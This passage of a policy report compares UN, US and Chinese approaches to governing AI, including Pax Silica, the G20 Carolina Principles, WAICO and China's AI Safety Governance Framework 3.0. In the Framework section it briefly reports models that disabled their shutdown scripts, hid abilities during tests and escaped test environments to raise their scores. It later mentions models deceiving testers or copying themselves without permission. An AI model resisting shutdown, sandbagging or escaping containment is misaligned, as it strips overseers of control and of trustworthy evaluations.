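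The practical results were mostly directories and networks. The UN launched an improved catalogue of its own AI projects. The United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* reports that only 87 of 623 initiatives involved more than one UN body, which suggests the catalogue was needed. More than 20 countries had nominated centres for a capacity-building network, and Guterres promised proposals for a global AI fund. These measures could help countries short of expertise, but they do not limit what a frontier developer may do.

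Opinions differ on whether the Dialogue could do more. Aneja and Gupta argue that the harms are already well documented and that the UN should move on to mandatory disclosures and enforceable red lines, though they acknowledge that it lacks the authority to enforce commitments. *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, assumes that the UN process cannot bind the United States or China. It argues that technical work among other countries is more promising, and supports Costa Rica's suggestion to agree on a minimum by 2027, such as shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports. That looks achievable and would at least help governments compare what has gone wrong in different countries.

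### Does shared evidence lead to shared obligations?

Supporters of a scientific panel for AI often have the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in mind. The IPCC published its first assessment in 1990, and in December of that year the UN General Assembly opened negotiations on a treaty. Governments adopted that treaty, the UN climate convention, in 1992, less than two years after the assessment.

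The obligation was weak, though, because the convention set no binding limits on emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 did set limits for richer countries, but the United States never ratified it. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target. The evidence grew stronger over this period, but the obligations still depended on what the largest emitters would accept. A better report on AI is therefore unlikely to persuade the United States or China to accept limits they do not want.

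The AI panel also has no treaty negotiation to inform, as the IPCC did early on. The Dialogue's mandate is to discuss cooperation and share practices, not to draft a treaty. Governments also have less of a stake in the AI panel's conclusions. They approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, which is slow and sometimes weakens the wording, but makes it awkward for them to disown the result. The AI panel does without this approval in exchange for independence and speed. An IPCC cycle takes six to seven years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, and an assessment of frontier models would be out of date long before then.

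Shared evidence can still influence individual governments. Participants in the Brookings discussion told Tanner and colleagues that the categories in the international safety reports (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) now appear in Chinese AI law. If other countries adopt the same categories, their rules will be easier to compare, even without an agreement.

The Dialogue will next meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, co-chaired by the UN ambassadors of South Korea and of Saint Kitts and Nevis. Egriselda López, the Salvadoran co-chair in Geneva, said in the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that governments would then decide on "common understandings" based on the Geneva summary and the panel's work. Governments will also have to consider the Dialogue's future. The panel's members have a three-year term, but Tanner and colleagues report that the Dialogue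 currently has a mandate to meet only once more.

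## The United States: opposition to global rules and coalitions of partners

The United States took part in the UN's Global Dialogue, but it had already rejected governing AI through a global body. President Donald Trump's administration, in office since January 2025, holds that governments should regulate AI through national law and cooperate with partners they trust. It has brought dozens of countries into its own agreements, most of which are about supply chains and economic growth.

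### The case against global rules

The American argument against global rules is based on the country's lead in AI. US companies build most of the frontier models, so a rule that slowed every developer equally would set the United States back the most. It would also put countries that comply at a disadvantage to those that don't, and foreign governments have no reliable way to tell whether a Chinese developer has held back a model.

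Officials also worry about bureaucracy. A UN agreement needs the consent of many governments and can be as hard to amend as it was to adopt, so it is poorly suited to a fast-moving technology. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, also thinks most new rules are unnecessary. He said in prepared remarks quoted by GDN Online that policymakers "should not treat every emerging technology as a first-of-a-kind policy problem". On this view, a medical regulator that already knows how to approve devices is better placed to judge a diagnostic model than a new AI agency.

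China would have a say in any global body too. In the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines*, a collection of comments from the think tank's experts, Kenton Thibaut writes that China has quietly spent years building coalitions of developing countries that vote with it at the UN. This account supports one of the administration's main fears, and it is more persuasive because Thibaut is otherwise critical of the administration's approach.

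Finally, the United States may not need a global agreement to control much of the danger. The UN's scientific panel found that the country has most of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters. The US government also has legal authority over most frontier developers, and its allies make many of the chips.

This argument is only partly right, and the others depend largely on it. American law does not bind Chinese developers, some of whom release open-weight models, and it protects people only if the government uses it. So far the firmest duties on American developers come from states such as California, while the federal government has relied on voluntary arrangements and, in one case, on export controls.

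### The AI Action Plan

The White House set out its programme on 23 July 2025 in America's AI Action Plan, which has three parts, on innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. In the third, the administration complained that too many efforts by international bodies had promoted burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct, or had been influenced by Chinese companies. It wanted American diplomats to oppose such efforts from inside those bodies.

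The plan would also have the United States sell allies a complete package of American chips, models and software, enforce its chip export controls more strictly, and press allies to adopt matching controls. Buyers would get advanced AI without having to build it, and Washington would gain customers less likely to turn to Huawei.

The administration treated frontier risk as real. In the plan, it assigned CAISI, the renamed US institute, to evaluate frontier models for national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Its disagreement with the Bletchley process is therefore mostly about who should deal with these dangers and how much doing so should slow companies down.

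Several of the Atlantic Council experts thought the plan would be hard to carry out. Thibaut said that it treats partners mainly as potential customers or obstacles, and that the State Department was cutting many of the staff who knew the international bodies best. Iria Puyosa expected developing countries to hesitate to depend on a power that seemed uninterested in their needs. Trisha Ray argued that the administration undervalued the influence that comes from setting an international agenda, including the power to keep a subject off it, which the administration used at the G20 a year later.

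### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is the main coalition Washington has built. The State Department launched it in December 2025 to secure the supply of chips, energy, critical minerals and other things that AI depends on. In remarks published by the Hudson Institute, Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who runs it, justified it as part of a race to invent the best technology, make American-led systems the "global default", and secure supply chains. He said opponents were using supply chains for political coercion.

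ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from an American technology think tank, lists seven signatories of the founding declaration: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Tanner and colleagues report that ten more partners, including Germany, the Netherlands, the EU, Argentina and Kazakhstan, joined at a summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026, and that Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement. By August ITIF counted 25 signatories, but Canada and Mexico, the United States' neighbours, had not signed.

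The founding text, the *Pax Silica Declaration*, is non-binding and general. In it, governments support "reducing excessive dependencies" and cooperating against dumping and overcapacity, and say they will try to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology.

Pax Silica has gained members faster than money. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million of foreign assistance into a Pax Silica Fund. Tanner and colleagues trace the money to an existing fund under the CHIPS Act, an American law that subsidises chipmaking. Bureaucracy Times, a small site that follows US agencies, could not establish how much of it Congress had approved or the department had spent (*Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026).

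The first project is a system for verifying cargo in Panama, where customs officers would use cryptographic records and AI risk scores to clear trusted shipments faster. The State Department offered up to $50 million for it, although the public listing gave the programme's total funding as $0. By 17 November, Bureaucracy Times had found no confirmed recipient, though there may have been one.

On 15 November 2026 ten governments signed a more detailed text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. They were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Park Jeong-min (2026) reported for the South Korean site iNews24 that Helberg expected Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden to sign the following week.

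Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) describes two kinds of assets the signatories want to protect. Sensitive technologies include software, materials and know-how that would give a hostile power a large military, intelligence or economic advantage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, energy networks and communications systems. The governments also proposed five working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and security and resilience.

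China objected to the declaration, though the signatories had not named China. Science and Technology Daily's *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026), an editorial in a Chinese state newspaper, called the declaration bloc politics that would raise costs for everyone. It argued that American export controls had already helped Chinese chipmakers to grow. It also quoted a Spanish think tank, which had said in January that Pax Silica had no mechanism for carrying out its principles. The working groups could become such a mechanism, but in November governments had only proposed them.

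### Does any of this concern the safety of models?

Pax Silica's three main texts contain little about what AI models might do.

| Text | Signatories | Main aim | Closest it comes to model safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration, December 2025 | 7, then 25 by August 2026 | Secure supply chains | "Trustworthy systems"; frontier models appear as one part of the supply chain |
| Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, June 2026 | 35 | Growth, investment and AI exports | Help for companies to "test, deploy, and scale" secure and trusted AI |
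| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | 10 | Protect technology and infrastructure | Protection against theft; a proposed group on security and resilience |

The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* shows the priorities most clearly. Its signatories support "pro-innovation regulation" and want to make it easier to build data centres and fund companies across borders. They make no commitments on dangerous capabilities or on testing models before release.

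Protection against theft is where the ten governments' efforts overlap with safety. If they make a frontier model harder to steal, they will reduce one route to misuse, but they won't prevent the model's own developer from releasing it with weak safeguards or losing control of it. The San Francisco signatories are concerned with who gets the technology, whereas the ministers in Seoul were considering whether some models should exist without further protection.

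The proposed group on security and resilience could still take up testing. Six of the ten signatories already have institutes in the Network, so the group would have the expertise.

The G7, another group of American allies, did not fill the gap. At their June 2026 summit in Évian, its leaders met the heads of several AI companies and adopted nine declarations, including one on protecting children from harmful AI. Tanner and colleagues note that the leaders' texts did not mention the G7's reporting framework for AI developers, though officials had updated it only a month earlier.

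### The G20 in Chapel Hill

Pax Silica's members were ready to work with Washington from the start. Members of the G20, a forum of large economies, were harder to persuade because they include China and Russia. The United States holds the G20 presidency in 2026, and on 1 and 2 September it hosted the group's innovation ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina.

A White House official said beforehand that Washington would ask members to create no new bodies for overseeing AI. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that such a request could be effective because a government can stop others from creating an institution without arguing about any particular rule, whereas it would have to defend the details of a rule it proposed. Canada signalled that it would argue for balancing innovation and public safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chip company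 Nvidia attended, and Elon Musk joined by video.

All G20 members, including China, accepted the non-binding Carolina Principles. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick called the agreement "a historic moment of unity" in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). A Bloomberg story in The Star, *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026), presented it as a win for the administration and Silicon Valley, and reported that the text calls on countries to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI.

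As published, *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (G20, 2026) discourages a global regulator but does not rule one out. In it, ministers agree to apply existing rules for each sector "where appropriate" and to aim new regulation at problems that existing law cannot adequately address. They also call on members to make their own policies and to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies", while leaving room for international discussions. Other members may have resisted an explicit ban, or the Americans may have decided that the phrase about sovereignty was enough.

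That phrase also helps explain why China could accept an American text. According to the Atlantic Council experts, Beijing treats national sovereignty as a basic principle of AI governance. The two governments mean different things by sovereignty, since the United States wants to free its companies from foreign rules and China wants to protect state control. But the principle gives both a reason to refuse foreign inspectors.

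### What the ministers left out

The Carolina Principles do not mention severe risk, frontier models, dangerous capabilities or loss of control. They mention risk only in general terms, such as "appropriate risk management" when companies try out products under a regulator's supervision. Ministers wrote more carefully about the danger of moving too slowly. They said they would consider "the opportunity cost of delayed or forgone adoption" when assessing a regulation, but did not say they would also consider the harm from releasing something dangerous too early.

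G20 ministers also issued a longer statement (G20, 2026). It refers once to "protecting our peoples from risks" and encourages members to advance the science of measuring AI, which might help the Network. It also affirms that "consumers will determine which AI models best meet their needs" through competition. Consumer choice works well enough for a writing assistant, because customers can tell whether the writing is good, but not for a model that helps a stranger make a pathogen, because the victims did not choose the model. A companion text on AI and prosperity (G20, 2026) covers skills and jobs.

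A supporter of the principles could reply that they don't mention AI's particular dangers because they cover all emerging technologies. The principles may also allow more regulation than their critics fear. No existing regulator of medicines or aircraft is responsible for an AI agent that escapes its operators, so a government could plausibly call such an escape a "novel consideration" and legislate.

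In the same week, the chair of the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, warned G20 finance ministers that cyberattacks using AI were the most immediate threat to financial stability. Stan noted that the warning came from the kind of multilateral body that Washington wanted other countries to stop creating for AI. G20 leaders are due to meet in Miami in December.

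### Access before release, and two withdrawn models

At home, the administration has moved towards more control over frontier models. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which sets up a classified process for designating "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before release. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order explicitly does not require a licence or permit.

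The purpose of the 30 days is unclear. The order does not directly mention testing. The Treasury and two security agencies lead the work, and the standards agency that houses CAISI is only consulted. CAISI has its own agreements to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but Tanner and colleagues could not tell whether the two arrangements would be connected. Three days after the order, Trump directed agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products.

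On 12 June, ten days after the administration signed an order that disclaimed licensing, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control directive that required it to seek the government's permission, as FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026) reported. Anthropic had to withdraw its two most advanced models and could not restore them until 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, described the result as a licensing system in practice in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

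The administration can defend this as partly consistent with its earlier position. It has always said that national governments should deal with national security risks, and it took a commercial product off the market faster than any international body could have. The episode is good evidence that one government can restrain a frontier developer under existing law. The action is harder to reconcile with Vance's warning in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry, because companies can plan for a published rule but the process for designating models is classified. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information about its framework.

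### What the withdrawal meant for allies

The timing of the withdrawal was awkward for American diplomacy, because Anthropic's two models were still unavailable on 25 and 26 June, when the State Department hosted the Pax Silica summit and invited 34 other countries to sign a statement about exporting AI together. A hospital or ministry abroad that had built a service on one of the models would have lost access to that model for nearly three weeks because of a decision in which its own government had no formal say.

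Helberg had warned that opponents could use dependency as a means of control. Allies could now see that they depended on Washington as well. Cameron Kerry, who worked on the briefing by Tanner and colleagues, argued in a separate Brookings commentary that the embargo "scorches its hopes to export American AI". This seems too strong, at least for governments, since ten new partners joined Pax Silica while the models were still withdrawn. They may have preferred American AI with interruptions to the alternatives, or cared more about minerals and chips.

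Allies are safer if Washington stops a dangerous model before it spreads. But they cannot easily learn which models worry the American government, or why, and they have no agreed right to ask. Ministers in Seoul had hoped to discuss thresholds that every country could see, but the United States now seems to apply an undisclosed threshold of its own.

### A warning passed between security agencies

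Some allies do get early warning through other channels. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, the two companies disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had told the US government first and that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods.

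The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026) reports that the United States then briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. On 2 December, three days before the companies' statement, the US National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to switch to newer cryptography sooner.

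Neither the Network nor any of the summits' organisers had a known part in this, and there were good reasons to leave them out. Sharing an unfixed weakness widely is dangerous, and British and American security agencies have exchanged secrets for decades. They already had security-cleared staff, secure lines and experts who could check the claim. This is the best recent evidence for the administration's view that alliances can handle serious AI risks without a global institution.

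But the arrangement depends heavily on trust. The companies chose to report what they had found, American officials decided whom to tell, and Britain appears to be the only other government that has publicly confirmed a briefing. Kenya's membership in the Network does not entitle it to a warning, even though its banks rely on the internet's cryptography as much as British banks do.

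## China: the UN, a new organization and safety rules at home

China's government wants the UN to lead AI governance, with developing countries fully involved. It also wants governments to stop using export controls and exclusive groups to hold other countries back. President Xi Jinping set out this position in the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. The Initiative also called for AI to remain under human control, a phrase Chinese officials have repeated since.

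The Global AI Governance Action Plan followed in July 2025, three days after the White House published its own plan. Just Security's *The AI Action Plans* compares the two and notes that the Chinese plan came from the World AI Conference in Shanghai, not directly from the government, so it is better evidence of the direction of Chinese policy than of binding requirements. The plan promotes AI in factories, hospitals and farming, and an "open flow of non-sensitive technology resources". It also calls for timely risk assessments and "categorized and tiered management", but it is vaguer about safety than the American plan, which named particular dangers and the agencies that should test for them.

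Xi backed the programme on 17 July 2026, when he attended the Shanghai conference in person for the first time. In remarks published by The Edge Singapore, he said AI should be "a symphony of international cooperation", not "a solo performance by a single country". At the G20 meeting in Chapel Hill in September, the deputy commerce minister Jiang Chenghua asked members to support the UN as the main channel for setting AI standards. He also called open source an effective way to close the digital divide, according to the Chinese business news service Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026).

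### The argument at its strongest

Frontier models will affect nearly every country, but very few countries build them. If those few write the rules with a handful of allies, every other country can only be a customer, and its supplier can cut it off. Governments saw this happen in June 2026, when an American order took Anthropic's two most advanced models off the market. CEIAS, a European think tank on Asia, thinks such sudden changes could make China look like the more stable and predictable partner.

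China can also offer open-weight models, which most American companies do not offer. A health ministry that has downloaded one can keep using it whatever Beijing or Washington later decides. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to a US congressional committee, Chan (2026) reported that developers from Japan to Africa were building on Chinese models because they perform well and cost little or nothing.

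Chan's evidence also partly supports China's complaint about export controls. The controls have slowed Chinese developers by making large amounts of computing power harder to get, but they have also pushed China to build its own chip industry. Nvidia had at least 90% of China's AI chip market before 2023, but by 2025 Chinese chips made up nearly 41% of that market. Chan still wants the United States to keep its controls on the most advanced chips, but rely on them less.

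China's position is also self-interested. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of comments on Xi's speech, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China sees the popularity of Chinese open models as a chance for Beijing to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. Johanna Costigan, in the same collection, doubts that China would put its promises of equality and cultural diversity ahead of its politics. For example, she finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting the language model that Taiwan is developing with its own government data and minority languages.

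By October 2026 China also had new export controls on AI itself. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, judged in its newsletter *AI Safety in China* that the controls would not end open-weight releases. They still make it harder for China to object to export controls on principle.

A more serious problem for frontier risk is that a universal forum has other priorities, as the UN's dialogue in Geneva showed. China probably can't have a forum that both includes everyone and moves quickly on frontier models.

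### The World AI Cooperation Organization

In July 2025, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI (China Daily, *China proposes global cooperation body on AI*, 2025). On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The UN Secretary-General attended the ceremony, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The next day he called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 Initiative, in a speech quoted in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

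The founding members include Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Kenya, Serbia, Pakistan and most of the countries of South-East Asia. Eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, had signed by the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November, 38 countries had signed.

Some WAICO members also work with the United States and do not seem to regard membership as choosing a side. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in late June and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later, and its president used the occasion to praise China's leadership. Kenya belongs to both WAICO and the Network of government testing institutes.

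Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, has gone through the WAICO agreement article by article. He lists six functions:

- matching members that need AI technology with members that can supply it
- cooperating to build capacity
- coordinating countries' AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards
- working together on AI science and an open-source ecosystem
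- promoting global governance of AI that converges with the UN's work
- cooperating with other international organisations.

None of these functions is about testing frontier models, setting risk thresholds or reporting incidents, although one of the organisation's four purposes is to address AI's risks together and promote AI that is "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy". Members could use the function of coordinating rules and standards to work on frontier safety, but the agreement does not require them to, and it covers only civilian AI.

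A council of all members will make WAICO's decisions, and its secretariat will be in Shanghai. The council should decide by consensus. If that fails, a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting can carry a decision, provided two-thirds of all members attend. With 38 members, 26 would have to attend, and 18 votes could be enough. China would therefore have no veto, though it would still have the advantages of being host and founder.

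Members will pay according to a scale of contribution classes borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail. WAICO may also accept money from individuals and companies, which could include AI developers, if the council approves and the money does not distort its purposes.

The agreement enters into force after only three ratifications. Magliveras warns that WAICO could begin with so few members that it would be little more than a bilateral arrangement. In November 2026, China became the first founding member to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

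### Is it mainly for show?

At a Brookings meeting a week after the signing, speakers called WAICO "more of an optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. Tanner and colleagues report that the speakers also pointed to the small number of high-level signatories, the absence of Western countries and the scarcity of African ones. The point about Africa now looks weak, because South Africa and Kenya were among the founders and Togo, Sudan and Tanzania signed within two weeks. The absence of Western countries matters more for frontier safety, because without the United States WAICO has no authority over the companies that build most frontier models.

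Schaefer is also sceptical. She notes that China's earlier attempts to set up organisations for governing technology have not been particularly successful, and she wants a broader range of countries to join before she believes WAICO is gaining ground. But she finds this offer more attractive than most, because many developing countries cannot afford the best American models and distrust institutions they did not help build.

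China answers that the organisation exists to do practical work, which would make Western membership and rules for frontier models the wrong measures of its success. The foreign ministry presented the proposal as a response to the hopes of the Global South and a way to bridge the AI divide, according to China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026). At the July conference, China's main planning agency released a collection of successful AI applications from more than 20 countries. It also published a cooperation plan for eight areas, including computing, open ecosystems and security.

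This is a fair answer to the complaint about membership, but China has yet to show results. It has described what WAICO will do, though the organisation is not yet fully operational. Some participants at Brookings suggested that China has so far helped other countries build capacity more through open-source models than through diplomacy. Companies released those models without needing WAICO. Much the same criticism applies to Pax Silica.

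A new organisation in Shanghai is in some tension with China's demand that the UN lead. Magliveras calls WAICO "a project devised and so far executed by one state" and thinks the UN's weakness encouraged it. China can point out that the agreement commits WAICO to the purposes of the UN Charter and to coordinating with UN talks. But governments that want to discuss common standards will now have to choose between Shanghai and Geneva, or pay to take part in both.

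### National guidance on frontier risk

WAICO's agreement contains little about frontier risk, but China's guidance for its own companies has become much more detailed. The main text is the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, writes it under the guidance of the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, and has published a version every September since 2024. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) presents the framework as a way of carrying out Xi's 2023 Initiative, so China regards its domestic guidance and its diplomacy as parts of one policy.

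The first version already addressed frontier risks substantially. In the second, TC260 warned that open-source models would make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models". Sheehan and Singer (2025), in their Carnegie Endowment analysis *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, considered the warning a significant development but the remedy unsatisfying, because TC260 proposed little more than better assessing how flaws spread from one model to others.

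TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) came out on 14 September. One of its five guiding principles includes preventing loss of control, and the committee wants shared guidelines for dealing with catastrophic AI risks. The framework describes models that avoided shutdown by altering or disabling the shutdown script, models that hid their abilities when they recognised a test, and models that broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores. TC260 adds that AI has begun to improve itself, and that people need to watch whether the speed and direction of this will escape their control.

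The framework is not binding, but Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), said regulators may use it as a benchmark when they supervise companies. Ignoring it could therefore be unwise for a Chinese company. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* explains the yearly updates as a way for the regulator to keep its influence without rushing to pass new binding law.

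China has binding rules on generative AI, but the best-known checks are about content. Just Security notes that the authorities vet models for agreement with "core socialist values" before deployment, and that models must refuse certain political questions. No published US federal law gives the government this much control over models before release, but these checks do not show whether a model would help someone make a nerve agent.

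### Companies, an institute and laboratories

At the Shanghai conference in July 2025, Chinese companies renewed the domestic safety commitments they had made in December 2024, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks and international cooperation. DeepSeek, one of the country's best-known developers, did not join the renewal, an absence that AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* calls conspicuous.

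The renewal took place under the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which China launched in February 2025. The Carnegie Endowment describes it as China's self-described counterpart to the AI safety institutes abroad. In Chinese it is named a research network, which is more accurate than "institute". CnAISDA gives foreign experts a Chinese body to talk to. In July 2026 it organised a closed-door meeting on frontier safety and critical infrastructure, according to Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026). It appears to have no power to demand a model from a company or delay a release.

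The best evidence of technical work comes from laboratories. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks, along with the results of risk evaluations. Concordia AI also runs its own monitoring platform, and in May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August its risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. This work is close to what the British institute does, but Concordia AI lacks a government's access to unreleased models.

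Some companies have also changed their behaviour. Concordia AI's 2026 newsletters report a staged release of the GLM-5.3 model, limits on the use of Kimi for cyberattacks, and a new safety department at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The companies took these steps while Chinese models were catching up, and a staged release is a real disadvantage for a developer that competes by giving its models away.

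| Measure | Who is behind it | How binding it is |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on generative AI | Internet regulator | Binding; the best-known checks concern content |
| AI clause in the revised Cybersecurity Law | Legislature | Binding law, but it adds no new requirements |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | TC260 | Guidance that regulators may use as a benchmark |
| Guidelines for AI emergencies | A standards body | Guidance, with only a brief reference to frontier risks |
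| Company safety commitments | Companies, since 2025 under CnAISDA | Voluntary |
| Frontier risk framework and evaluations | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Voluntary |

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* is the source for details of the law and the emergency guidelines. In China, as in the United States, the national measures that cover frontier risk most fully require the least of companies. This could change, as Xi's July speech called for new AI laws and systems for monitoring risks and responding to emergencies. Schaefer expects more testing before release and stricter limits on what companies may publish.

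### What "anquan" means

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. TC260 translates it as "safety" in the English title of Framework 3.0, but the same word is the "security" in "cybersecurity" in the committee's own name. So Chinese officials could agree to "AI safety" in a joint text and mean something much broader than the governments at Bletchley did, including protecting the state from hostile foreigners or unwelcome speech.

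There is good evidence that Chinese officials use "AI safety" in a broader sense than governments did at Bletchley. Concordia AI reported that leaders at the Communist Party's most important meeting of 2024 classed AI safety with national security and public safety, alongside cybersecurity, biosecurity and natural disasters. Framework 3.0 includes illegal output from models among the risks. It also lists foreign export controls among AI's "inherent safety risks", and TC260 says certain countries use these controls to cut off the supply of chips and software. Governments at Bletchley were worried about what models might do, and would have treated a chip shortage as a trade dispute.

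*Anquan* also includes safety in the sense meant at Bletchley and in Seoul, which covers a model that deceives its testers or disables its own shutdown script. On misuse, TC260 writes at length about AI agents that carry out cyberattacks, and in September 2026 the internet regulator drew attention to biological risks. The technical part of *anquan* overlaps so much with the Western idea of safety that scientists on both sides could probably use the same tests.

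The views of political leaders are harder to judge. Xi's speech in July included his first known mention of "loss of control" in connection with AI specifically. Writing in DigiChina's collection, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies does not think it shows that Chinese leaders worry about AI alignment in the way the international safety community does. "Control" in Chinese AI policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. An essay published the day before the speech in the party's main theoretical journal suggested an even wider meaning that included preserving human judgment. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group sees a "subtle but meaningful" change, because leaders used to leave safety to the end of their speeches and Xi gave it a prominent place. She adds that China still imposes only modest requirements on the underlying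 models.

Participants at the Brookings meeting said that Chinese companies talk about superintelligence in much the same terms as American ones, while state policy focuses on spreading AI through the economy. Many Chinese scientists also share the concerns raised at the Bletchley summit. In 2025, leading Chinese and foreign scientists signed a statement in Shanghai calling for red lines and for AI that is safe by design, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*.

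English usage has also moved in the Chinese direction, as the renaming of Britain's institute shows. A joint text would be safest if it left out the general word and described the specific behaviour, such as a model copying itself to another machine without permission.

### The American and Chinese positions compared

The two governments differ most on the forum and on chips. On the other three points, their policies are closer than their speeches suggest.

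| | United States | China | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum | National law and trusted partners; no global regulator | The UN as the main channel, with WAICO beside it | No, though both insist on national sovereignty |
| Binding rules | Voluntary federal framework, but has used export controls to withdraw two models | Wants a global framework with broad consensus; frontier guidance at home is voluntary | Largely in practice: neither has accepted binding international limits |
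| Open-weight models | Encourages them and leaves release to the developer | Encourages them, but warns of misuse and may tighten the rules | Mostly |
| Chips | Restricts exports of advanced chips to China | Condemns the restrictions, builds its own chips and resists imports from Nvidia | No |
| Human control | Funds research on "interpretability, control, and robustness" | AI must always remain under human control | In principle, though "control" can mean different things |

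China sounds more open to binding rules than the United States, but Xi's "framework with broad consensus" has no published provisions that would stop a Chinese company from training or releasing a model. Just Security concluded in 2025 that both governments treated safety as a real concern but put economic growth first. That still describes TC260's priorities a year later. In Framework 3.0, the committee makes innovation the first task and managing risk the starting point for its rules.

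Open-weight models are the least comfortable area of agreement. China and the United States each want the world to build on their own country's models, so they have little reason to propose a common limit on releasing them. TC260 acknowledges that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that its developer cannot repair every copy, but it also criticises closed models as hard for outsiders to audit. Chan told Congress that investigations by CAISI and others had found Chinese models easier to jailbreak than American ones, which makes Chinese releases a concern for the United States as well.

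Chips are the hardest point to settle because each government sees its own policy as a matter of security. The United States restricts chip sales in order to slow a rival, and China treats the restrictions as a danger. Schaefer describes China's "hard line on NVIDIA chip imports" as part of a decade-long contest over whose technology the developing world will use. Because China is not simply asking to buy more chips, an American offer to relax the controls might win less cooperation on safety than it would have in 2023.

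Human control is the most promising point for a narrow agreement, and some Chinese experts have suggested a practical first step. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, leads a TC260 working group whose vice-chairs include an official from a police ministry research institute. At the group's first meeting in March 2026, he called for exploring how countries could recognise each other's evaluation results, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. If American and Chinese testers agreed on what counts as refusing to shut down, their governments' different uses of the word "control" would matter less.

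## Direct talks between the United States and China

American and Chinese officials have also discussed AI directly, in 2024 under President Joe Biden and again in 2026, when the subject came up at all three of Trump's meetings with Xi. After meetings, each government usually releases its own account, and officials add to it in speeches and interviews. Some of the results that got the most attention in November 2026 were reported only in such remarks, so it matters who reported each one and whether the other side has put it in writing.

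### Geneva and Lima in 2024

Fudan University traces the official talks to November 2023, when Biden and Xi met in San Francisco two weeks after the Bletchley summit. At the meeting, Biden promised to bring experts together to discuss the risks of AI (Ruhl, 2024, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*).

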